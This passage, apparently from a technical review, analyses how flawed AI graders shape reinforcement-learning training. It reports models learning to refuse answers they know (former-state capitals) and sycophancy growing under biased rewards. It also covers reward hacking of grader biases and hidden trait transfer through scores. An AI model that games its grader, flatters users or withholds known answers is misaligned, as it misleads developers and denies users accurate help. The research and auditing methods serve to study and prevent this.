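| 50% | 73% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In real training, GRPO can seldom reward a very rare behaviour because few groups of sampled answers contain it. A phrase that occurs in one answer per thousand, for example, appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. Auditing a grader therefore also requires checking what the policy writes before training.

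Wang and colleagues tested this kind of failure by adding a known bonus to a grader's scores while they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO. The bonus rewarded particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing or self-praise. They tried each of these four biases on two sets of tasks, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations. They suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in the other two for the model to discover it in time, but they did not test this by making the behaviour more common.

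A bias can also fail to grow because the answers it favors are worse. Suppose that answers with the stock phrase are 0.15 worse in quality than the others, but the grader gives them a bonus of 0.1. At a strength of 10, training reduces the phrase from 10% of answers to about 6%, while a fair grader would have reduced it to about 2%. A developer who compared the model before and after training would see an improvement, even though the bias had left the phrase more than twice as common as it should be.

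Growth in a behaviour doesn't prove that the grader is biased toward it. If longer answers really are better, training with a perfect grader will also make the policy's answers longer.

In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, how soon the model started exploiting a rewarded behaviour also seemed to depend on how strongly that behaviour was associated with good answers, as measured early in training. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, and the model took about 460 to 480 steps to start exploiting it. It took 68 to 116 steps for the three behaviours that were about equally common in good and poor answers. This fits the theorem, since learning to answer well works against a behaviour that is more common in poor answers. With only six successful runs, though, other differences between the behaviours could explain the pattern.

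### Selecting the best of several answers

Best-of-$N$ selection doesn't change the model itself, but developers use it both when answering users and to choose examples for further training. If 10% of answers have the stock phrase and the phrase always outranks its absence, the winner has the phrase whenever at least one candidate does. For 16 candidates, the chance is

$$1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$$

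The size of the bonus makes no difference here, because selection uses only the ranking. But if the answers differ in quality by more than the bonus, plain answers will often win and the effect will be weaker.

Shapira and colleagues prove a covariance formula for this case as well. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than $y$. The change in the behaviour is

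$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\bigl(g,\; U^{N-1}\bigr)$$

With 16 candidates, $U$ is raised to the 15th power, so nearly all the weight goes to answers close to the top, and an answer at the median gets almost none.

### How GRPO can inflate a tiny bonus

Standard GRPO divides each answer's gap from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose eight answers all deserve the same score $s$, and the grader gives one of them $s + b$ because of a stock phrase. The group average is $s + b/8$, so the favoured answer is $7b/8$ above it and the other seven are $b/8$ below. The standard deviation is

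$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{8}\left[\left(\frac{7b}{8}\right)^2 + 7\left(\frac{b}{8}\right)^2\right]} = \frac{\sqrt{7}\,b}{8}$$

and the favoured answer's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$\frac{7b/8}{\sqrt{7}\,b/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$$

The size of the bonus cancels out, so an undeserved bonus of 0.01 gives an answer the same advantage as a bonus of 0.5, or as being the only correct answer in the group.

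The exact advantage depends on how the standard deviation is calculated. The formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) divides the sum of squares by the number of answers, as above. The sample standard deviation divides it by 7 instead of 8, which makes the advantage about 2.5. Programs also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, a bonus of 0.01 still gets an advantage of about 2.6, but a bonus of 0.0001 gets only 0.7.

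The bonus has less effect when the answers in a group really differ in quality. If the standard deviation is 0.2, a bonus of 0.01 adds only about 0.04 to an answer's advantage. The problem is therefore worst when answers tie, which could happen more often as a policy learns to satisfy all the main criteria of a rubric. The grader's quirks may then determine which answers training favours.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, found the same problem in models that recommend films, books or music. They considered rewarding a title according to the share of Reddit users who had suggested it. They calculated that, with 40 users, a title suggested by only one can get the same advantage as a title suggested by all 40. One run with this kind of reward became unstable after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47.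 A run on another model, with controls on list length, trained normally, so Li and colleagues call the calculation a worst case.

They also show that rewards of only 0 or 1 avoid this distortion. In a group of eight with at least one success and one failure, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes little. Rubric scores are often fractions and don't have this protection.

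Developers can remove or change the division by the group's standard deviation. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares three training methods by how they handle this number. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so a bonus of 0.01 gives an advantage of 0.00875. Developers can also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which is rarely close to zero. Neither change is clearly better overall, and Li and colleagues found that dividing within each group improved the results of their smallest model.

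Wang and colleagues also varied the size of their bonus from 0.3 to 1.0. A larger bonus made the model start exploiting the grader sooner. After that, the format bias took about 140 steps to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers at every bonus size. They attribute this similar pace to how hard the format was for the model to write, but dividing by the group's standard deviation may also have contributed.

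### Why extreme scores matter

When optimization is weak (small $\beta$), the weight $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so a behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it have a higher average reward than answers that don't. As $\beta$ rises, the exponential gives more weight to the highest rewards, and a few extreme ones can make a behaviour more common even if its average reward is lower.

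Suppose ordinary answers score 1 and flattering answers usually score 0, but one flattering answer in a hundred contains a phrase that earns it a score of 3. At the start of training, 10% of answers are flattering.

| Strength $\beta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering answers | 10% | 5% | 7% | 31% | 77% |

An audit of average scores would show that the grader gives flattery lower scores, and a short training run might confirm this. Shapira and colleagues give an example of the opposite pattern, in which a behaviour first grows and then shrinks.

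Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider the case where scores have no limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They find that whether a KL penalty can prevent this depends on the tails of the grader's error, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large errors are rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to work.

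For example, suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^3$. The starting model then scores above a million once in $10^{18}$ answers. A policy that did so once in 100,000 answers would raise its average reward by about 15, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be about 0.0003. Almost all of its answers would be as good as before, so the higher reward would bring no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist for any heavy-tailed reward, however tight the limit on KL divergence. Training might never find such a policy, since it samples a few answers at a time and is very unlikely to come across answers this rare.

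If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, strong optimization does improve quality. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, although the evidence from random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with an extreme score, but using the highest-scoring text they found in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by only 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13.

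A reward with fixed limits, such as a rubric score between 0 and 1, rules out this kind of failure. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, the sum from the rules is also limited, but the helpfulness score usually has no fixed maximum. But limits don't prevent ordinary amplification. In the earlier example, the stock phrase reached 69% with a bonus of only 0.3.

### Overoptimization of reward models

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements of what happens when training optimizes a policy too far against an imperfect reward. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models on most of them. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

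They fitted a formula to each method. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score is approximately

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c\,\ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between methods and reward models. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = a/2c$, and optimizing further makes the answers worse. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, then confirmed it with 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score.

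In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy moved but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Independent, light-tailed noise cannot explain why the gold score falls. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depended on answer quality, though heavy-tailed errors in OpenAI's reward models are another possibility. They show that a grader can be right on average at every level of quality and still mislead training. If it scores excellent answers precisely but ordinary answers erratically, the highest scores go to ordinary answers that it happened to overrate.

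The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. GPT-4 judged the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data to this picture. In their mathematical model, the real gain in quality can be no more than

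$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Developers should therefore let $K$ grow only as fast as the logarithm of $M$. Going further risks optimizing errors. In tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the square root of the logarithm of $M$, although the plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model.

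In those tests, the gold model both labelled the comparisons and scored the results, so training on more labels brought the reward model closer to the scoring standard. If a biased grader labels the comparisons, the reward model will also learn the grader's bias more accurately as the number of labels grows.

### Testing and correcting the amplification

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

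The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ selection to answers from a different model. Sycophancy increased with $N$ on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

The covariance formula is a mathematical identity, so no experiment could refute it. The test is still useful because it showed that average scores on one model's answers predicted the direction of change in another model's answers. However, the agreeing and correcting answers came from different instructions, so the reward models' scores may partly reflect tone.

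To stop the amplification, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that show the behaviour:

$$r_{\text{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda\,g(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They prove that, among all policies that show the behaviour no more often than the starting model, this correction produces the one with the lowest KL divergence from the policy that uncorrected training would have reached. In the stock-phrase example, $m_1/m_0$ is $e^{\beta b}$, so $\lambda$ equals $b$ and the penalty exactly cancels the bonus.

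The right penalty can change with the strength of optimization. In the flattery example it is zero at a strength of 1 and 0.47 at a strength of 3, so a developer who sets it during a trial run with weak optimization may find it too weak later. The correction also leaves the behaviour as common as it was before training. If the behaviour is sometimes appropriate, the correction would stop it from increasing even where it should. Shapira and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the penalty only when the user is wrong.

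Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they suggest a single penalty that keeps average sycophancy from rising. They did not train a model with it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a similar penalty. Any such penalty needs a detector that recognises agreement, including subtle agreement through selective framing. If the detector misses some forms of agreement, the policy can learn to use those.

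## What a trained model takes over from its grader

The covariance theorem shows how training changes a model's answers to a given prompt. Users mostly ask questions that were not in the training data, so a grader's error does lasting harm only if its effect carries over to new questions. Some errors carry over almost completely and others hardly at all.

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) found across 814 training runs that a wrong verdict on a single answer mostly affects that one question. But if a grader tends to reject correct answers to a whole kind of question, the trained model may stop answering that kind altogether.

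### Learning when to say "I don't know"

Yue and Vance trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the grader accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". Answering therefore had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each run used GRPO with a KL penalty for 120 steps, on 750 questions from one of three public collections: PopQA, TriviaQA or NQ-open. The test used about 750 other questions from the same collection.

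Five open models with 8 to 13 billion parameters each read a question and an answer, without seeing the reference answer, and gave the probability that the answer was right. Yue and Vance compared these graders with a program that checked answers against a key, with the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, and with one of the five, Qwen3.5-9B, when it could see the reference answer. They also built artificial graders whose errors they placed by hand.

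The obvious rule is to accept any answer with a probability above 0.5. Under this rule, the Qwen3.5 grader accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models learned to answer almost every question. Llama gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new PopQA questions, compared with 11 when it trained with the answer key. Telling the grader to accept only answers it was certain of made little difference.

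Yue and Vance therefore raised each grader's threshold until it accepted 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. They also tried a "key-matched" setting, at which the grader accepts as many answers as the answer key does. Such strictness has a cost even for a perfect grader. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the grader accepts only a share $A$, it must reject at least this share of the right answers:

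$$1 - \frac{A}{\rho}$$

About 83% of Llama's answers to the PopQA training questions were right. A grader that accepts 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35/0.83). The grader's biases determine which right answers it rejects.

### Verdicts on single answers

A lenient grader accepts some wrong answers, and the policy trained on its rewards learns to repeat them. On training questions, graders accepted wrong answers from their own policy 34 percentage points more often than other graders accepted the same answers. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points.

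Yue and Vance also built a grader with no learnable pattern. It ran each wrong answer and its question through a hash, a function that turns text into an arbitrary but repeatable number, and accepted the answer if the number fell in a range that covers 35% of cases. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions, the rate expected by chance.

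The graders' correct verdicts carried over to the trained models little better. For comparison, Yue and Vance had the untrained model answer each question 32 times and abstain on the questions where its answers agreed least, matching the trained model's abstention rate. A policy that had learned from its grader which answers to trust should beat this rule. On a scale where a right answer scores 100 and "I don't know" scores 50, policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below the rule, those graded by Sonnet scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose grader saw the reference answer scored 1.0 point above it. Both gains are small enough to be chance. By tracking the answers question by question, Yue and Vance estimate that a grader's knowledge corrected about one new answer in a hundred.

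Their explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the policy already gives, and that the grader is absent when a new question arrives. The policy then has to rely on its own confidence and whatever it has learned about kinds of question. Training still saves work, because the trained model does in one answer what previously took 32 samples and a vote.

### The capitals of former states

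To test for errors on one kind of question, Yue and Vance listed 270 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day states. They asked the models for the capital of each state, using only states whose capital questions were not in the training data. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones. Yue and Vance count these capitals as known.

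The 750 PopQA training questions included 17 about the capital of a former state, and Llama answered 12 of them correctly. At the 35% setting, the Qwen3.5 grader rejected 11 of those 12 answers because its threshold was about 0.98, not because it lacked the relevant knowledge. For example, it gave "Rome", as the capital of the Roman Republic, a 0.96 probability of being right.

After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the former capitals it knew, answering "I don't know" even for the Roman Empire. It still named almost all present-day capitals. The table gives the share of known former capitals that each model refused to name.

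| Trained with | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 grader, threshold of 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 grader, accepting 50% | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 grader, accepting 35% | 82% | 98% |
| Answer key with random rejections | 18% | 54% |

The models in the last row abstained about as often as those trained with the strict Qwen3.5 grader. Strictness alone therefore made Llama lose about half of its former capitals, and the rest of the loss came from which answers the grader rejected. Three other graders, from the Mistral, Gemma and OLMo families, produced similar losses at the 35% setting.

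When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" while Llama was writing, so that it had to give some other answer, it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name. The strict grader had mainly changed whether the model answered. It also did some damage to knowledge, since accuracy on ordinary test questions fell by 1.8 points when the models had to answer all of them.

### Changing twelve verdicts

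These results do not yet prove that the twelve training answers caused the loss, because a grader that rejects them may differ from other graders in many ways. Yue and Vance therefore replaced the grader with a fixed list of the Qwen3.5 grader's rejections at the key-matched setting, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5% of the former capitals it knew when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Across three runs of each kind, the highest result with the answers accepted was 13% and the lowest with them rejected was 79%.

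They ran a similar test with a stricter list, copied from the Mistral grader. Llama refused 31% of the former capitals when none of the twelve answers were rejected, 85% when four were rejected and 97% when all twelve were. Four verdicts out of 750 were enough to make Llama refuse most of the former capitals. Qwen refused 15%, 41% and 76% in the same three conditions.

For models to single out the capitals of former states for refusal, the training data had to include both rejected answers about those capitals and accepted answers about other capitals. In some lists, all answers about capitals were accepted and all answers to other kinds of question were rejected. Models trained on these lists abstained on about two-thirds of new questions, but refused at most 2% of questions about the capitals of former states. When the rejections were instead scattered at random through a list, Llama refused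 most questions about the capitals of both former and present-day states.

### A stronger bias than the grader's

The trained models' refusal rates differed from their graders' rejection rates. At the 35% setting, the OLMo grader rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama model trained with this grader had a refusal rate of 89% for former states and 5% for present-day states. Across the four graders, Llama also refused to give 62–95% of the former capitals that its grader would have accepted.

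The reward offers a partial explanation. If the policy can recognise a question about a former state but cannot predict which answers the OLMo grader will accept, answering earns an average of 0.16. Saying "I don't know" earns 0.5, so the best strategy is to refuse every time. For present-day states, answering earns 0.54, so it is best to answer every time. The policy therefore turns the grader's lower average reward for answers about former states into a nearly all-or-nothing rule, which amplifies the grader's bias on questions that training never included.

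This reasoning does not predict individual cases well. At the key-matched setting, the OLMo grader rejected five of the twelve training answers, but Llama refused only 7% of the former capitals. Yue and Vance found that a rule based on expected reward alone did not explain the differences between graders either. Qwen also amplified less, usually refusing a smaller share of former capitals than its grader rejected.

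### Why overall scores miss the loss

This problem barely shows up in accuracy or the abstention rate. At the 35% setting, models trained with the AI graders withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, while models trained with random rejections withheld 26.6 at the same overall abstention rate. The AI graders concentrated the refusals on particular kinds of question without increasing their number. Only 11 of the 750 questions in the ordinary PopQA test asked for a former capital that Llama knew, so losing all 11 answers would hardly change the total.

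The loss also appears at settings that a developer might reasonably choose. At the key-matched setting, Llama trained with the Qwen3.5 or Mistral grader earned nearly as much true reward as at the default threshold and gave a third as many wrong answers. But it also refused an average of 42% of the former capitals with the Qwen3.5 grader and 38% with the Mistral grader, against 4–5% with equally strict random rejections. Runs varied widely, from 10% to 68% for the Qwen3.5 grader, so one good run doesn't guarantee that the next will avoid the problem.

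Yue and Vance found a similar loss for questions of the form "In what country is X?". They tested the saved models on 2,569 new PopQA questions. Models trained with strict graders refused 83% of the country questions that Llama had answered correctly almost every time before training. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. At the key-matched setting, though, the graders did no more harm to answers on country questions than random rejections did.

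A program used as the grader can cause a similar problem. The NQ-open answer key, which compares text with short reference answers, rejected 37–39% of correct answers. These errors affected all kinds of questions, and the policies learned to refuse in general. In four of six runs, Qwen answered "I don't know" to every question. Those models did lose knowledge, because when Yue and Vance forced them to answer, they were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

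### A majority vote of five graders

Combining several graders is a common remedy for bias, but it works only if their errors differ. When one of the four graders rejected a correct PopQA answer at the 35% setting, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. Yue and Vance trained models with a majority vote of all five graders, set to the same strictness. The vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, depending on the model, and the trained models refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they knew.

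The vote separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual graders did, so a developer could relax the threshold. At one relaxed threshold, the vote would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers. Yue and Vance did not train a model with it, so the benefit is unproven.

*Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of combined graders for rubric rewards, similarly concludes that combining graders reduces their individual biases but does not eliminate those they share. Its method also discards the answers on which the graders disagree most. The paper warns that this could remove cases where one grader detected a safety problem that the others missed.

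### Length and form

A policy can also learn what form of answer its grader rewards and use that form for any question. Yue and Vance built a grader that usually accepted wrong answers if they had at least five words. In all eight runs with graders that rewarded long answers, the policy also gave longer answers to new questions.

Dividing an error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions puts different errors on a common scale, where 0% means the error does not carry over at all and 100% means it carries over fully.

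| Grader's error | Share that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers picked by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects a random half of every type of question | 4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that other graders reject | 9% |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 67% |
| Mostly rejects eight recognisable types of question | 77–87% |

The 4% figure is very uncertain, but the pattern is clear. A grader's error carries over to the policy if it depends on something the policy can recognise in the question or control in its answer. The distinction between random error and bias is therefore too coarse, because the hash grader's mistakes are systematic but the policy cannot extend them to new questions.

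A preference for a certain form of answer can be useful. Llama trained with the OLMo grader answered NQ-open questions in full sentences, which made its answers about twice as long as before. Among the questions it answered, it corrected about a third of those it had previously got wrong, compared with 12% when trained with the answer key. In an extreme harmful case, a smaller model trained without a KL penalty answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its grader accepted.

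### Rewarding the model's own majority answer

Since the graders' knowledge barely carried over, Yue and Vance tried training without it. They had the untrained model answer each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of the answers agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. This method needs no AI grader and no labels for the training answers, and it treats questions about former states differently only if the model itself is less certain about them.

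Across both models and all three question collections, the method scored on average 0.2 points below the answer key, well within the margin of error. Qwen refused to answer on 9% of the former capitals it knew, and Llama on 11%. A strict vote, which required all 32 answers to agree, raised these rates to 24% and 59%.

The method fails when a model is confidently wrong. When 20 to 25 of Qwen's 32 answers to a TriviaQA question agreed, the shared answer was right only 47% of the time. Training on these answers taught the model to answer too often, and it scored 3.4 points lower than it did when trained with the answer key. Requiring at least 27 matching answers fixed this, but a developer needs some labelled answers to choose that threshold, and a hundred gave only a rough estimate of it.

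Better graders still help. Models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher than those trained on their own majority answers, and training with the grader that saw the reference answer gave a gain of 3.1 points. At the usual threshold of 0.5 or its equivalent, neither grader caused the models to lose any of the capitals. But when Yue and Vance applied the 35% setting to the grader with the reference answer, models picked up its pattern of rejections too. The clearest losses therefore come from strict thresholds, mostly with graders about the size of the policy, and large laboratories can often afford better graders.

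The evidence is strong for this task because the causal tests change so little, but how far it applies to other tasks is unknown. All the questions have short factual answers, and both of the lost categories come from PopQA. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, the blind spots carried over more weakly. Yue and Vance also prepared an experiment on open-ended requests, with 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful prompts in ten categories. They trained no model because the two graders they tried did not concentrate their wrongful rejections in any category, which left no blind spot to pass on. Mu and colleagues had found that weak graders lead to more refusals of harmless requests, but did not check whether those refusals fell on particular subjects.

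### Preferences hidden in labels

Someone who thinks of asking about former states can find that blind spot. Other experiments test for subliminal learning, in which a model takes over a preference that has no visible connection with the answers. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model could acquire another model's traits, such as a favourite animal, by training on lists of numbers the other model had written.

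Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether labels alone could have this effect. A neutral copy of Qwen 2.5 7B wrote five continuations of each list of numbers. A second copy, with instructions saying that it loved cats, lions or pandas, served as the grader. For each continuation $c$, the researchers calculated

$$\Delta s(c) = \log P(c \mid \text{animal instructions}) - \log P(c \mid \text{neutral instructions})$$

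This score is high for lists that the instructions about the animal made more likely. Magistrali and colleagues labelled the highest-scoring list as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, which they describe as one bit of information per comparison. Choosing the two lists from five also carries information, so the total is about 4.3 bits, which is still very little.

The researchers trained one model on the labels, another on the same labels reversed, and a control model on labels from a grader with only neutral instructions. Some models learned by imitating the preferred lists, and others through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They then asked the models 50 versions of a multiple-choice question about their favourite animal. The table gives the share of questions on which the model trained on normal labels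 favoured the target animal more than the model trained on reversed labels did. If there were no effect, the share should be about 50%.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating preferred lists | 70% | 96% | 84% |
| DPO | 82% | 96% | 52% |
| DPO, labels from written verdicts | 0% | 12% | 34% |

The results for cats and lions suggest that labels can pass on a preference even when the answers contain only numbers. Magistrali and colleagues also repeated the process, using the trained models to write new lists. The effect grew for all three animals when the models imitated preferred lists, but shrank for all three with DPO. A hidden preference therefore does not always get stronger from one round to the next.

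The last row is closer to normal practice, since the grader chose between two lists in writing. All three of its results are in the wrong direction, because the reversed labels increased the preference more. A grader that had been fine-tuned to prefer the animal did better for lions and pandas but still failed for cats. The effect is much clearer when researchers read probabilities directly from the grader than when they use its written verdicts. The study's margins of error account only for the choice of questions, not for variation between training runs.

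### Preferences hidden in scores

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same effect in GRPO. Their policies were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, both much smaller than the models in the other experiments. Each policy wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47. The grader was the same base model as the policy, instructed or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. The reward was the log-probability the grader assigned to the list, so the policy never saw anything the grader had written.

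The main difficulty was that training changes a model's apparent preferences for many other reasons. Kim and Choi therefore trained models in pairs, with the same starting weights and prompts but different graders, for example one that preferred sloths and one that preferred lemurs. They measured $B$, the average log-probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur" in 40 sentences about favourite animals. If $\Delta B$ is the change in $B$ during training, the transferred preference is

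$$S = \frac{\Delta B_{\text{sloth grader}} - \Delta B_{\text{lemur grader}}}{2}$$

In one set of eight pairs, $B$ fell by an average of 0.59 with the sloth grader and 0.77 with the lemur grader. Both groups moved toward lemurs, so looking at either one alone would have given the wrong impression of the grader's effect. The sloth grader's models moved less, so $S$ is +0.09.

Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages:

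1. **Emission.** The preference has to affect the scores. For invented words, graders favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. For numbers, the preference appeared as a slight bias toward larger or smaller values.
2. **Absorption.** The favoured strings have to be ones that move the policy toward the animal when training makes them likelier.
3. **Transfer.** These small pushes have to accumulate over 80 training steps, while the policy and the strings it writes keep changing.
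4. **Behaviour.** The changed probabilities have to affect the answers that the model gives.

The first two stages combine in a formula for the first training step:

$$\Delta S \approx \eta \sum_i d(c_i)\,k(c_i)$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $d(c_i)$ is half the difference between the two graders' advantages for string $c_i$, and $k(c_i)$ measures how closely making that string more likely is tied to preferring the animal. Like the covariance theorem, the formula predicts a change only when the reward and the behaviour vary together. Even a strong preference in a grader can have no effect if it favours the wrong strings.

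The experiment had 48 combinations of model, type of grader, type of list and pair of animals. In two of them, the untrained model broke the format rules too often. Kim and Choi found transfer in 17 combinations at a false-discovery rate of 5%, which means that about one in twenty such findings should be false. Another combination narrowly missed that limit. In all 18, the model moved in the grader's direction, and six of the 18 used only numbers.

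To check the cause, the researchers split the reward into the part both graders shared and the part that differed between them. Removing only the part that differed eliminated the transfer in both combinations tested, although the models changed as much overall as before.

The trained model may pick up an association with the animal from its grader more than a liking for it. When Kim and Choi instructed the grader to hate the animal, transfer still occurred in three of the six combinations they tried. A neutral mention of the animal was enough in two.

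The effect is very small. For a typical $S$ of 0.035, the two graders' models differ by a factor of $e^{0.07}$, or about 1.07, in the ratio of the probabilities they give the two animals' names. Even the largest established value of $S$ gives a factor of about 1.18. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in twelve combinations, the chosen animal shifted in two, by less than one percentage point, and neither shift remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Individual runs also vary so much that a single pair of models is almost useless for estimating the average. This adds to the doubts about the labelling experiment, which describes only one trained model per condition.

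### Graders from other model families

Kim and Choi then replaced each grader with one built on the other model family. The new graders' preferences still affected their scores in 45 of the 46 usable combinations, but none showed clear transfer. Sixteen tests with larger, 8-billion-parameter graders also found no transfer, even when the grader came from the same family as the policy. Each model seems to express the preference through different strings, which do not move another model in the same direction.

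Averaged over all combinations, $S$ was 0.002 with graders from the other family, but the uncertainty extends to about 0.005, roughly a third of the 0.016 average with same-model graders, so the effect may still exist. Even so, choosing a grader built on a different model seems to reduce the risk of hidden transfer. It protects much less against a shared blind spot, since the Mistral, Gemma and OLMo graders all taught Llama to refuse questions about the capitals of former states.

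A policy that grades itself comes closest to the conditions in which Kim and Choi found transfer. DeepSeek-V4 was trained partly in this way, but it marks answers against rubrics. Kim and Choi's reward was a log-probability, which can reflect tiny differences between strings that usually wouldn't change a rubric score. Transfer still occurred when they kept only the order of the eight scores, but a rubric with a few possible scores would produce ties.

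### Rudeness, harshness and persuasion

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that a developer might want to avoid. They told one grader in each pair that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The policies still wrote only invented words or numbers. Kim and Choi tested twelve combinations, with 40 pairs of models for each.

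At the end of training, six combinations showed a clear change in how the model described its own manner. Four changes were toward the grader's preference and two were away from it. In one of those two, the model became more likely to call itself polite after training with the grader that preferred rudeness. The largest change was in Qwen3-1.7B, which described itself as harsher after training on invented words.

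Measurements on the untrained model partly predicted the transfer. The three combinations with the weakest absorption showed none, and the other nine all at first moved in the predicted direction. By the end of training, the predictions were much less reliable because the relation between the scores and the trait had changed as the models learned.

In three combinations, all with Qwen3-1.7B, the trait also affected the model's choice of self-description by up to one percentage point. Kim and Choi calculated these choices from the probabilities of answers such as "I am harsh". They did not test whether the models wrote ruder or harsher replies to users.

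## Auditing a grader before training

Before training starts, developers can still reword a grader's prompt, replace the grader or leave out tasks that it grades inaccurately. An audit shows which of these changes they need. It has four steps: comparing the grader's verdicts with people's, editing answers to measure suspected biases, searching for biases that nobody suspected, and predicting which flaw the policy will exploit first.

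### Step 1: Comparing the grader with people

People label a set of answers, and the grader marks the same set. The auditor then calculates the grader's false-positive rate and its false-negative rate (the share of good answers that it rejects). The policy can exploit faults that the grader accepts, and wrongful rejections can teach the policy to stop answering, as happened with the capitals of former states.

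A high overall agreement rate can hide such an error. The twelve answers that decided whether Llama would name those capitals made up 1.6% of its 750 training questions. A grader could wrongly reject every answer of a kind that rare and still agree with people 98.4% of the time.

Overall agreement also flatters lenient graders. If 90 of 100 test answers are good, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

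$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often the people and the grader each accept an answer. For the grader that accepts everything, both are 0.9 and kappa is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluates 21 graders from nine providers and reports that developers usually rely on uncorrected agreement, which systematically overstates how well a grader tells good answers from bad ones.

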